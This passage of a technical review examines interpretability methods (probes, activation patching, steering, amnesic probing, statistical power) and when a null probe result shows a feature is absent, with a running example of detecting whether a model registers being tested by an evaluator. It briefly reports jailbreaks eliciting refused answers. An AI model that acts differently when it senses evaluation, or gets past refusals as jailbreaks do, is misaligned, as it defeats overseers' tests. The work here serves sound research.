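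Laubrock used patching to test whether these differences affect the answer, exchanging activations between the base and SFT versions of Apertus after layer 16 of 32. The table gives the model's d′ on the textbook summaries.

| Positions exchanged | Base model with SFT activations | SFT model with base activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| The text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Everything after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

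The whole difference came from the question and the answer cue after the text, with almost none from the text itself. The same was true of OLMo 2, but the two models differed in lower layers. Exchanging the text had no effect at any of the 12 layers tested in OLMo 2, while in Apertus it transferred between about a fifth and two thirds of the difference at most layers up to the twelfth. Post-training therefore also changed something in how Apertus encodes the text.

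Stitching together layers from the base and SFT models suggested that the change came from weights in early layers. Apertus reached a d′ of 0.59 with its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, and −0.50 with the opposite combination. Both values lie outside the range of the two original models, as with the hybrid described earlier, so they locate the change only roughly. Still, weights in the early layers altered what later positions took from the text, so the change was not a late adjustment of the output.

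### When post-training repairs an answer

Post-training helped with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the table, 4.54 is the highest d′ that could be measured.

| Model | Base probe | Base answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
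| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The two Gemma base models put at most about a quarter of their probability on the answer words, so their scores are less reliable. The training data may explain why negation improved and authorship did not. Laubrock found 2,685 requests in OLMo 2's SFT data to judge statements true or false, and none to judge whether an AI wrote a text.

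The perfect probes do not establish Laubrock's conclusion that every base model had combined the fact with the negation and that some failed to use the result. Every statement in the set is negated, so a statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe trained on this set can be perfect by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the sign, even if the model has not processed the word "not".

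A transfer test supports this simpler explanation. Probes trained on affirmative statements scored −1.28 on negated ones in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in Apertus, as expected if the direction mostly tracked whether city and country match. After SFT, the scores were 0.69 and 3.05. If the activations had encoded only the match, along one direction in both kinds of sentence, the base scores should have been close to −4.54, so the base models may also have encoded some of the negated meaning. Training one probe on affirmative and negated statements together would be a fairer test.

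Patching also suggests that SFT did more than train OLMo 2 to use an existing feature. Laubrock replaced the base model's layer 12 activations with the SFT model's at the statement's positions alone, which produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could use the new activations, so the old ones must have lacked something or held it in a less usable form. The result was similar when the statement came before the question and its activations therefore could not depend on the question. In Apertus, the statement contributed at most 23%, and most of the improvement appeared at the positions after it.

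In OLMo 2, the poor answers were a better guide to whether the model had the feature than the probe's perfect accuracy. A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a feature, but a successful probe outweighs it only if the probe's training data rule out that the probe is detecting a simpler feature.

### Moral framing

Some features seem to have no effect on an answer until after post-training. In *Decoded but Unused*, an ICML workshop paper, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) collected 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and described each event once sympathetically and once in condemning terms. They then compared Gemma-3-4B's logits (the raw scores it converts to word probabilities) for "Yes" and "No".

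| Gemma-3-4B | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift in the verdict, in logits | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and verdict directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The verdict direction is the difference between the model's output weights for "Yes" and "No". If the framing direction has a component along the verdict direction, the framing can shift the verdict directly. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the base model already encodes moral framing, but that this encoding has no causal effect on the judgment until instruction tuning connects the two.

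The result is convincing for the average verdict, because the 95% interval for its shift runs from −0.09 to 0.16 logits and excludes any shift close to the tuned model's. But with 100 dilemmas, an interval that wide implies that the shifts in individual verdicts had a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits. Changing the description therefore moved the base model's verdicts slightly, in no consistent direction. The base model may also use the framing when predicting other text, since it learned to continue documents and a condemning passage presumably makes condemning words more likely to follow.

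It is less clear what the probe detected, because sympathetic and condemning passages use different words. In *Decoded but Unused*, the probe was at least 85% accurate at every layer of both models, including the earliest, which would fit a feature that depends heavily on vocabulary. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier project page on 40 of these dilemmas, gives a peak accuracy of 80% after controlling for writing style. The base model may therefore encode a sympathetic tone but nothing about how blameworthy the act was.

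For the tuned model, interventions confirm that the framing affects the verdict. Replacing the outputs of ten selected attention heads with their averages removed 59% of the shift, while replacing those of ten random heads removed none on average. At layer 20, removing a four-dimensional subspace for framing reduced the shift by 76%, while removing any of 20 random subspaces reduced it by at most 23%.

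### Answers that a model refuses to give

A refusal is even weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a wrong answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three instruction-tuned models questions they tend to refuse, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, often produced a number anyway. The researchers were interested in the number the model would give, whether or not it was true.

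They then gave the models a harmless prompt, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained probes on the last activation to predict the jailbroken answers. For the average IQ of countries, the correlation between the predictions and the jailbroken answers was above 0.8 across models. Probes trained on a base model's activations and answers sometimes predicted the tuned model's jailbroken answers about as well as the tuned model's own probes did. This worked best for countries and worse for political figures and invented names.

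The jailbreaks alone show that the models could produce an answer. The probing results also show that a probe can predict this answer from the activations before anyone has asked for it, and often still can after post-training. But the activations may not contain the refused number itself. For instance, they probably encode a country's region and wealth, which a probe could combine into a good guess at a stereotyped IQ.

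Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that tuned models actively use the information. They had the models choose which of two occupations has more of some attribute and converted the choices into a score for each occupation. For IQ and the percentage of women, these scores had rank correlations above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. This consistency doesn't show that the models use the information, because the choices and the probe's predictions could both depend on the occupation's social status, for example, without the choices depending on the direction that the probe reads. To test for use, the researchers would have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the choices changed.

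### Altered activations that a model cannot report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked the gap between what a probe could identify and what the model answered over the course of pretraining. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and altered one by adding a vector to its activations. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation there. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered, and tested whether a probe at the last token could identify the same sentence.

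| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in pretraining, the probe found the sentence almost every time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). The finished base model answered well without any post-training. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model saw no examples.

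The model's success also depended on which layer received the vector. The finished base model reached 89.6% at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6. An experimenter who tried only layer 6 could have seriously underestimated what the model can report.

The untrained network is the clearest case of information that can be decoded but is not used, because its later layers have not learned to do anything with the traces of the altered sentence. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that, even for the trained model, the probe scores do not show that the answer is based on the information the probe decodes.

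### Removing a feature to see whether the model uses it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early test of use. They removed a feature from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until they do no better than always guessing the most common label.
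4. Let the model predict words from the altered activations.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words. (The words were visible in the input, which made the task easy.)

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
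| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified where phrases start with accuracy well above the baseline, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it only in earlier layers. Whether a feature seems useful can also depend on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

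They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a feature's importance for word prediction (rank correlation 0.085). With only six features, that figure is compatible with a strong correlation in either direction. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a decodable feature need not affect an output.

Removing information from a model's activations can do unrelated damage. To erase part of speech, the procedure removed 585 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points. For grammatical relations and hidden words, targeted and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.7%, so the drop doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure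 with two more precise ones. Random removal did more damage than the original procedure in two of three cases, but this did not happen with LEACE or with mean projection, which removes only the directions that separate the class means.

Even a precise method removes whatever correlates with the feature. If test prompts are more formal than ordinary ones, erasing the test direction also erases some formality, which may change the answers. Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by giving the model the correct label back and retraining its output layer. If performance recovers, the missing label can account for the damage. Performance recovered fully or almost fully for most features, but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had probably destroyed something besides the label.

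### Grammar without a readable parse tree

A model can also perform well when the probe for the relevant feature does not. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) trained probes on 32 models to recover a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. They compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model succeeds if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

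None of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted which models were better at grammar overall. The best-known kind explained about 5% of the variation (p = 0.117). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents gave a significant correlation. The authors suspect that this correlation was spurious, because a control probe trained on word meanings instead of grammar also predicted one set of grammatical results.

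Comparing whole models is a weak test, because most of them had similar grammar scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the probe and the model on single sentences. In the example, this means checking whether the model chooses the right verb when the probe links "guests" to "donate". For most models, the two succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time in three of four difficult sets of sentences. Unrelated outcomes would agree about that often. For example, if each were right 60% of the time (an invented figure), they would agree in 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of cases.

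To choose a verb, these models might encode that the subject is plural without encoding the whole parse tree, or they might encode the tree in a way that these probes cannot read. A poor probe score for parse trees is therefore weak evidence that a model will make grammatical mistakes. The study included no interventions, so it cannot show whether the models use the trees that the probes do recover.

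### When an intervention acts through something else

Steering and patching change the activations directly, but this does not fully avoid these problems, because an intervention along a direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction for the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for an evaluator and −1 for a real user, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 for both kinds of prompt. The evaluator prompt is then at (1, 0) and the user prompt at (−1, 0). Now let an experimenter patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, replacing the user prompt's component along v with the evaluator prompt's:

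patched = (−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) · v = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second entry from 0 to 1, so the output changes as it would if the model used the feature. In an ordinary run, the differences between the prompts in this activation do not affect the output. The patch acts through a route that the model does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in real models when they searched for the direction whose patching changed the output most. Such a search favours directions like v, because they combine a part that differs between the prompts with a part that affects the output. The researchers think patching in the residual stream is less prone to this error than patching inside a layer. Replacing a component's entire activation also avoids the error in this example, since replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) changes nothing that later layers use.

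The difference of means in the example is (2, 0), so steering with it would correctly have no effect. But with only 16 pairs of prompts, the estimated direction also contains noise, and adding a large enough multiple of it could change the output. As controls, Laubrock steered with random directions and with the differences between the means of random halves of the same class. The second control is suitable here because those differences contain sampling noise but nothing systematic. It would also strengthen the results on steering with the evaluator direction.

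An intervention can also have little effect even though the model uses the feature. The model may store the feature in several places, or other components may take over when an experimenter changes one, a possibility that Makelov and colleagues also mention. Or the chosen direction may capture too little of the feature. *Shingeki no Features*, a project page, reports that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference between verdicts in Gemma 3 4B. In later experiments with 100 dilemmas, replacing the whole activation at layer 20 recovered 52% in one direction and 89% in the other. Someone who had only tried steering could have concluded that the model made almost no use of the framing.

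## How a probe can miss a feature that is there

A probe can score at chance on a feature that the model has and uses. Suppose a probe for "AI evaluator" against "real user" reaches an AUROC of only 0.52 on held-out prompts. The experimenter has tried one label, one family of probes, one position and layer, and one set of prompts. A poor choice of any of these can produce the same score as a missing feature. (So can too few training examples, a cue diluted in a long prompt, or a probe moved to a checkpoint where the directions have rotated.)

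### The wrong label

The best-known false negative comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer GPT on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. The training data did not include the state of the board, but the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

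| Error rate across layers | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20.4–23.1% | 26.7–28.9% |
| Small neural network as probe | 1.7–11.3% | 25.4–26.4% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Because the network predicts both players' moves, they labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

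| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Nanda and colleagues confirmed by steering that the network uses these directions. They changed the owner of one disc by adding a direction to the activations, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

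A disc's colour is an XOR of its owner and whose turn it is, so a linear probe cannot get the colour from those two features alone. But it can recognize empty squares, because the list of moves shows which squares are occupied. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 77% of squares (0.53 + 0.47/2). The linear probes' accuracy was close to that, so they had probably learned very little about colour. Scoring the occupied squares separately would have shown this.

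The non-linear probe's large lead over the linear one suggested that the model represented the board in some form. Splitting the data by turn could also have revealed this. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those turns should have succeeded. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that they also learn the board layout.

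The label "test" could fail in the same way. Suppose a model tracks whether the person asking already knows the answer. The asker knows it for a benchmark question or a teacher's quiz, but not for a staged office task or a real office request. If benchmark questions and staged tasks count as tests, and quizzes and real requests count as ordinary use, the model's feature has the same average in both classes. A linear probe for "test" would find nothing, although the model makes a closely related distinction.

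### Features without a single direction

Whether a feature counts as linear can depend on how the experimenter describes it. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects, a quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. The neuron represents the squared distance linearly but the distance itself non-linearly.

Other features need more than one direction under any simple description. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several. Days of the week and months lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in addition problems lie on spirals in three other models. A linear probe can still read some facts from a circle. The following results hold for an idealized circle with the twelve months at equal distances:

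| What the linear probe has to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| January or another month | Perfect |
| First or second half of the year | Perfect |
| Odd-numbered or even-numbered month | Chance |
| Number of the month, from 1 to 12 | R² of 0.63 |

If a model represents the months as evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order, a straight line can separate January, or any six consecutive months, from the rest. But a logistic probe cannot tell odd months from even ones, because both groups have their average at the centre of the circle. A linear probe can only partly predict the month's number, because December lies next to January. A researcher who tested only for odd and even months might conclude that the model does not represent the month at all.

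Lee and colleagues also describe facts that models have learned well but a linear map does not capture. A linear map can closely approximate the activation for a capital from the activation for its country, but the same method fails for companies and their chief executives. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps tended to work for pairs that often occurred together in the training text. If that pattern is general, linear probes may be less reliable for subjects that the training text rarely covers.

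Researchers usually check whether a linear probe has missed a non-linearly encoded feature by training a small neural network as a second probe, with the same controls for memorization. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on sentences such as "The cup is above the table." In an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model, linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly and did as well as non-linear ones, so there was no sign that they had missed non-linearly encoded information.

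A gap in accuracy between the linear and non-linear probes is harder to interpret. In the Othello case, the gap came from the choice of labels, and the model did represent the board linearly. If both probes fail, a different non-linear probe might still succeed.

### Linear form with non-linear effects

A two-dimensional plot is a poor test for a linear feature, because the directions that separate the classes may not fit into two dimensions. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) studied how OLMo 2 models represent instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym," using eight instructions that a language model had reworded 200 times each. A linear probe on the activation at the instruction's last token identified the task with over 98% accuracy, but straight lines could not separate the tasks in a two-dimensional projection. A linearly decodable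 feature can also seem unimportant when an experimenter intervenes on it.

For the causal test, they replaced the instruction with a filler token and inserted the activation from the original instruction's last token. They then measured how highly the model ranked the right answer. When the task was to say whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together helped more than the sum of patching each alone:

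effect(3 and 7) > effect(3) + effect(7)

Someone who patched one layer at a time could have concluded that the model made little use of the instruction's representation.

Part of this result may come from the measure, 1 divided by the answer's rank. An improvement from rank 100 to rank 10 adds 0.09, while one from rank 10 to rank 1 adds 0.9. Two tenfold improvements can therefore look as if they strengthened each other. Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the logits, which is better evidence. But they ran their significance tests on the ten layer combinations with the largest joint effects, which favours the inequality.

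Even if the interaction is real, the instruction may still be represented linearly. Processing at later tokens may require information about the instruction from several layers, and patching one layer may supply too little of it.

### The wrong token or layer

A model may hold a feature at one position or layer but not at another. In a model trained on Othello games, a linear probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before the first attention layer and 98.9% accurate right after it. Before that layer, the activation reflects only the latest move.

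In their instruction experiments, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced how information flows from each token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. The instruction's last token usually had the most paths that favoured the right answer. The exception was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." In that instruction, the full stop after "fly" had more of these paths. The first sentence is already a complete instruction, so an experimenter who always probes the end of the instruction may miss the more important position.

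Nemotron3-49B is the clearest case for the evaluator direction. Heidari and colleagues found a last-token AUROC of about 0.8 in its earliest layers and values near chance in all later ones. If they had probed only at two thirds of the model's depth, as Laubrock does to avoid picking the best layer, they would have reported a null result.

When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all tokens, a difference between the two groups of prompts appeared from the middle layers onward. The AUROC there was about 0.3, so the sign was reversed, and MASK prompts generally scored as more like "real user" than the real users' messages did. The direction also ordered the benchmarks inconsistently, so a threshold they had set with GSM8K and TruthfulQA put MASK on the wrong side.

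Averaging therefore recovered information that separates MASK from WildChat, but not clearly a feature for being tested, which should put all three benchmarks on the same side. The last-token result in the middle layers is still weak evidence of absence, because the activations at other tokens differed between the two groups. Heidari and colleagues don't know why Nemotron differs from the other five models, but they suggest that its post-training may have spread the signal over more tokens.

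To check for this problem, an experimenter can probe each layer at several positions, such as the last word of the message and the end of the template, and also probe the average over all tokens. They can also use a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The experimenter should choose the best combination of layer and position on separate data.

### Features that the prompts do not call for

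A model may compute a feature only when it helps to predict the next token. In the Othello network, the probe's accuracy on the board fell toward the end of the game. From about move 30 onward, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. Near the end, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough to find the legal moves.

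The board still mattered in these late positions, since steering the network's representation of it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network computes the late board less accurately because it has a simpler method, or learned the simpler method because it computes the late board poorly. In either case, someone who probed only end games would underestimate how well the network can represent a board.

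This problem is especially likely with base models. A base model treats "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" as a line in a document. If a tax question follows, the next words will probably be about tax whoever is asking, so the model may not represent the scene as a test, even if it can do so in other contexts, such as a story where a character becomes suspicious. Du and colleagues addressed this problem in their truth experiments by putting four worked examples before each statement.

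The experimenter could also make the next word depend on the feature. For example, every prompt could end with "The assistant suspected that this conversation was", and the probe could read the activations at "was". The ending is the same for both classes, so it does not reveal the label. If the probe succeeds only with this ending, the model can work out that it is being tested when that helps predict the next word, but may not do so on ordinary prompts.

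A behavioural check can show whether the prompts work as intended. Before probing, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether each model gave the right type of answer, such as a colour when the instruction asked for one, even if the answer was wrong. Most models did so more than half the time on most tasks. For the evaluator prompts, one could compare the probabilities of "a test" and "genuine" after the added ending. If the cue doesn't change these probabilities, the prompts may not be eliciting the feature, or the model may lack it.

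The choice of benchmark matters for the same reason. Heidari and colleagues used MASK to count the model's remarks about tests because MASK's prompts pressure the model to mislead someone, which gives it much more reason to comment on the situation than arithmetic problems do.

### Interference from other features

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but a language model may represent many more features than that. It can do so if the features' directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, because every active feature adds a little to the score along the others' directions.

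To estimate this effect, suppose that being tested shifts the activation by a distance δ along its own direction. Suppose also that about m other features are active in each prompt, that they vary independently from prompt to prompt, and that each has strength r and a random direction in d dimensions. Their combined interference along the test direction has a standard deviation of about r√(m/d), so

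d′ ≈ δ / (r√(m/d))

With d = 4,096, m = 500 and δ = 1, this gives:

| Strength of each other feature, r (invented) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for being tested | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The test feature is equally strong in all three columns, but an experimenter could easily mistake the last column for a null result.

If the interfering features occupy only a few directions, a linear probe can subtract them, as the tilted direction (1, −1) did with task length in the first section. The covariance correction Σ⁻¹w does the same. But if the model represents far more features than it has dimensions, the interference fills the whole space and no linear probe can avoid it. A sparse autoencoder may then help, because it relies on only a few features being active at once, but it may not give a faint feature its own entry.

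### Small directions and strong penalties

A probe can also miss a feature that is free of interference but accounts for very little of the activations' variance. A linear probe needs a large weight to use that feature's direction, and the L2 penalty discourages large weights. In Kutluozen and colleagues' random vision network, too strong a penalty halved the probe's R².

Take an activation with two entries and invented values. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and nothing to do with testing. The second is 0.1 for tests and −0.1 for ordinary prompts, with noise of 0.02, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. With 100 prompts in each class, the class averages of the first entry will typically differ by about

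10 × √(2/100) ≈ 1.4

through chance alone. Under a very strong penalty, logistic regression follows the difference of means, which is about (1.4, 0.2). On new prompts, the first entry then makes the score vary by about 14, while the true difference between the classes is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The AUROC is about 0.5. A weak penalty would let the probe put nearly all its weight on the second entry and separate the classes.

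The difference-of-means probe also has this weakness, regardless of the penalty. Matched pairs reduce it, because irrelevant entries tend to be similar within a pair and cancel out. Keeping only the directions of greatest variance before fitting the probe makes it worse, because this can discard the feature altogether.

Standardizing each entry solves the problem in the example, but it may not help if the feature is spread thinly over thousands of entries that each vary mostly for other reasons. In that case, the experimenter can try penalties across several orders of magnitude and choose among them by cross-validation. The covariance correction is another option if there are enough prompts to estimate Σ.

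### A parallel in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have compared a failed decoder with direct recordings of the neurons. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue, or voxels, each containing many neurons. In multivariate pattern analysis, researchers train a classifier on the pattern across voxels, much as they would train a probe on activations.

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, applied this method to areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In every area, the classifier could recover the angle of the face from the imaging data, in agreement with recordings from single neurons. Neurons in the front areas also carried strong information about whose face it was, but the classifier could not recover this from the imaging data. According to the researchers, it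 failed because neurons that respond to the same identity are only weakly clustered, so a voxel mixes neurons that respond to different identities.

Decoding viewpoint successfully showed that the scanner and the classifier worked, but it did not make the null result for identity trustworthy, because the brain arranges the two kinds of information differently. Similarly, a probe that easily finds sentiment in a language model may still miss a feature that the model represents in a different form.

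Averaging brain activity over voxels can hide a signal that is present in the pattern, as *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* points out. In *Hearing faces and seeing voices*, a study of five people, average activity did not differ significantly between four identities anywhere in the brain, but classifiers trained on local patterns in the same data scored above chance in every participant.

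Averaging a probe's scores over tokens can hide an effect. If a test raises the score by 1 at one token and lowers it by 1 at another, the average over the two tokens doesn't change. The scanner's limited resolution causes a similar problem, but researchers who probe language models can record every entry of every activation, so the loss here comes from the averaging.

### Causes and checks

| Cause of the false negative | Example | Check |
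|---|---|---|
| Label does not match the model's feature | Black and white discs in Othello | Score each class separately; split the data by a second variable, such as whose turn it is |
| Non-linear form | Months on a circle | Add a small non-linear probe; try several labels for the same feature |
| Intervention at one layer only | Instructions in OLMo 2 | Patch layers in combination |
| Wrong token or layer | Evaluator direction in Nemotron3-49B | Probe a grid of positions and layers, and choose on separate data |
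| Prompts do not call for the feature | End games in Othello; base models reading a plain prompt | Make the next word depend on the feature, and test behaviour first |
| Interference from other features | Superposition | Correct for covariance; try a sparse autoencoder |
| Small variance and a strong penalty | Kutluozen and colleagues' random network | Standardize the entries and tune the penalty separately for each model |
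| Averaging cancels the signal | Face identity in brain imaging | Probe the tokens separately or learn their weights |

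## When a null result counts as evidence of absence

To conclude from a probe's null result that a feature is absent, an experimenter needs an argument like this one:

1. If the activations encoded the feature in the stated form, this probe would probably have found it.
2. The probe did not find it.
3. The activations therefore probably do not encode the feature in that form.

The measurement settles step 2, so the conclusion depends on step 1. "The stated form" covers the kind of probe, the token, the layer and the prompts. Specifying these narrowly makes step 1 easier to defend but the conclusion less interesting. For example, finding no linear signal at the last token of layer 20 on these 400 prompts does not rule out a strong signal one token earlier.

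### How far a null result should lower belief

The word "probably" hides another input, which is how plausible the feature was before the experiment. By Bayes' theorem,

P(present | null) = π·m / (π·m + (1 − π)·a)

where π is the belief before the experiment, m the chance of a null result if the feature is present (the miss rate), and a the chance of a null result if it is absent. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms has a = 0.95.

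| Miss rate m (invented) | Belief after a null, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% | 65% |
| 70% | 42% | 87% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% |

With a miss rate of 20%, a null result lowers the probability that the feature is present from 50% to 17%. With a miss rate of 70%, it lowers the probability only to 42%. In the last row, a null result is equally likely whether the feature is present or absent, so the experiment provides no evidence either way.

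The miss rate also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the probe misses a linear feature 20% of the time, and a present feature has a 30% chance of taking a form the probe cannot read, in which case the probe misses it 95% of the time. The miss rate for "present in some form" is then 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 43%, and a null result lowers belief from 50% to 31% rather than to 17%. A larger test set reduces the 20% but not the 30%.

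### One failed probe and many

Lee and colleagues hold that a linear probe may fail only because linear probes cannot recover the structure well. They cite work from 2021 in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Yetman agrees that one failed probe is poor evidence of absence, but regards the failure of all attempted probes as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. Yetman thinks the model is then probably relying on something like a look-up table.

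These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different conclusions. A feature is linearly absent only if every possible linear probe fails, and the experimenter has trained only one. But linear absence means that the classes have the same mean activation, and more data lets the experimenter estimate those means more precisely. A null result from a linear probe can therefore be good evidence of linear absence.

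Yetman's broader conclusion is too strong as stated. Nikolaou and colleagues' results on injectivity suggest that information about the text is almost never missing from the last activation. Repeated failure is evidence only that the kinds of probe the experimenter tried cannot access the feature.

Further null results are stronger evidence of absence if the probes would miss a present feature for separate reasons. Suppose each of three probes misses a present feature half the time and gives a null result 95% of the time when the feature is absent. One null result lowers the probability that the feature is present from 50% to 34%, and three lower it to 13% if the misses are independent. But the misses could share a cause, such as prompts that do not call for the feature. Suppose this cause occurs 40% of the time and makes all three probes miss, and each probe otherwise misses a present feature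 one time in six. Each probe still misses half the time, but all three miss together 40% of the time, so three null results lower the probability only to 32%. A fourth probe on the same prompts would then add almost nothing, but a first probe on new prompts could add a lot.

### The smallest signal a test can find

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, turn the first step of the argument into a calculation of statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They study probes for gender, race, religion and age, but the formulas apply to any two classes.

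If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC on a held-out test set averages 0.5, with variance

σ₀² = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test items. For n items split evenly, σ₀ is about 1/√(3n). A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a detection when the AUROC exceeds 0.5 + 1.645σ₀. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the probe's true AUROC has to be about

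0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842) · σ₀

| Test items, half in each class | σ₀ | AUROC detectable with 80% power | The same with Hai and Li's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.029 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.545 | 0.56 |

The correction in the last column is for cross-validation. The formula for σ₀ assumes a fixed probe and fresh test items. In cross-validation, each item's score comes from a probe that trained on the labels of the other folds, so the scores and labels are no longer independent. When Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, the AUROC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula predicts, and a nominal 5% test gave false alarms 7% to 11% of the time. They multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which brought false alarms down to between 2% and 4%. A single held-out test set needs no correction. Repeating the cross-validation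 with five random splits and treating the results as five independent measurements gave false alarms at least 22% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which Laubrock's related chat messages, for example, are not.

Searching over layers also reduces statistical power. Heidari and colleagues tested their direction on 200 prompts, enough to detect an AUROC of 0.60 at one layer chosen in advance. If they checked forty layers and divided the 5% significance level by forty to limit false positives (a Bonferroni correction), the smallest AUROC they could detect would rise to about 0.66. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so this correction is stricter than necessary, and the shuffled-label test would give a fairer threshold.

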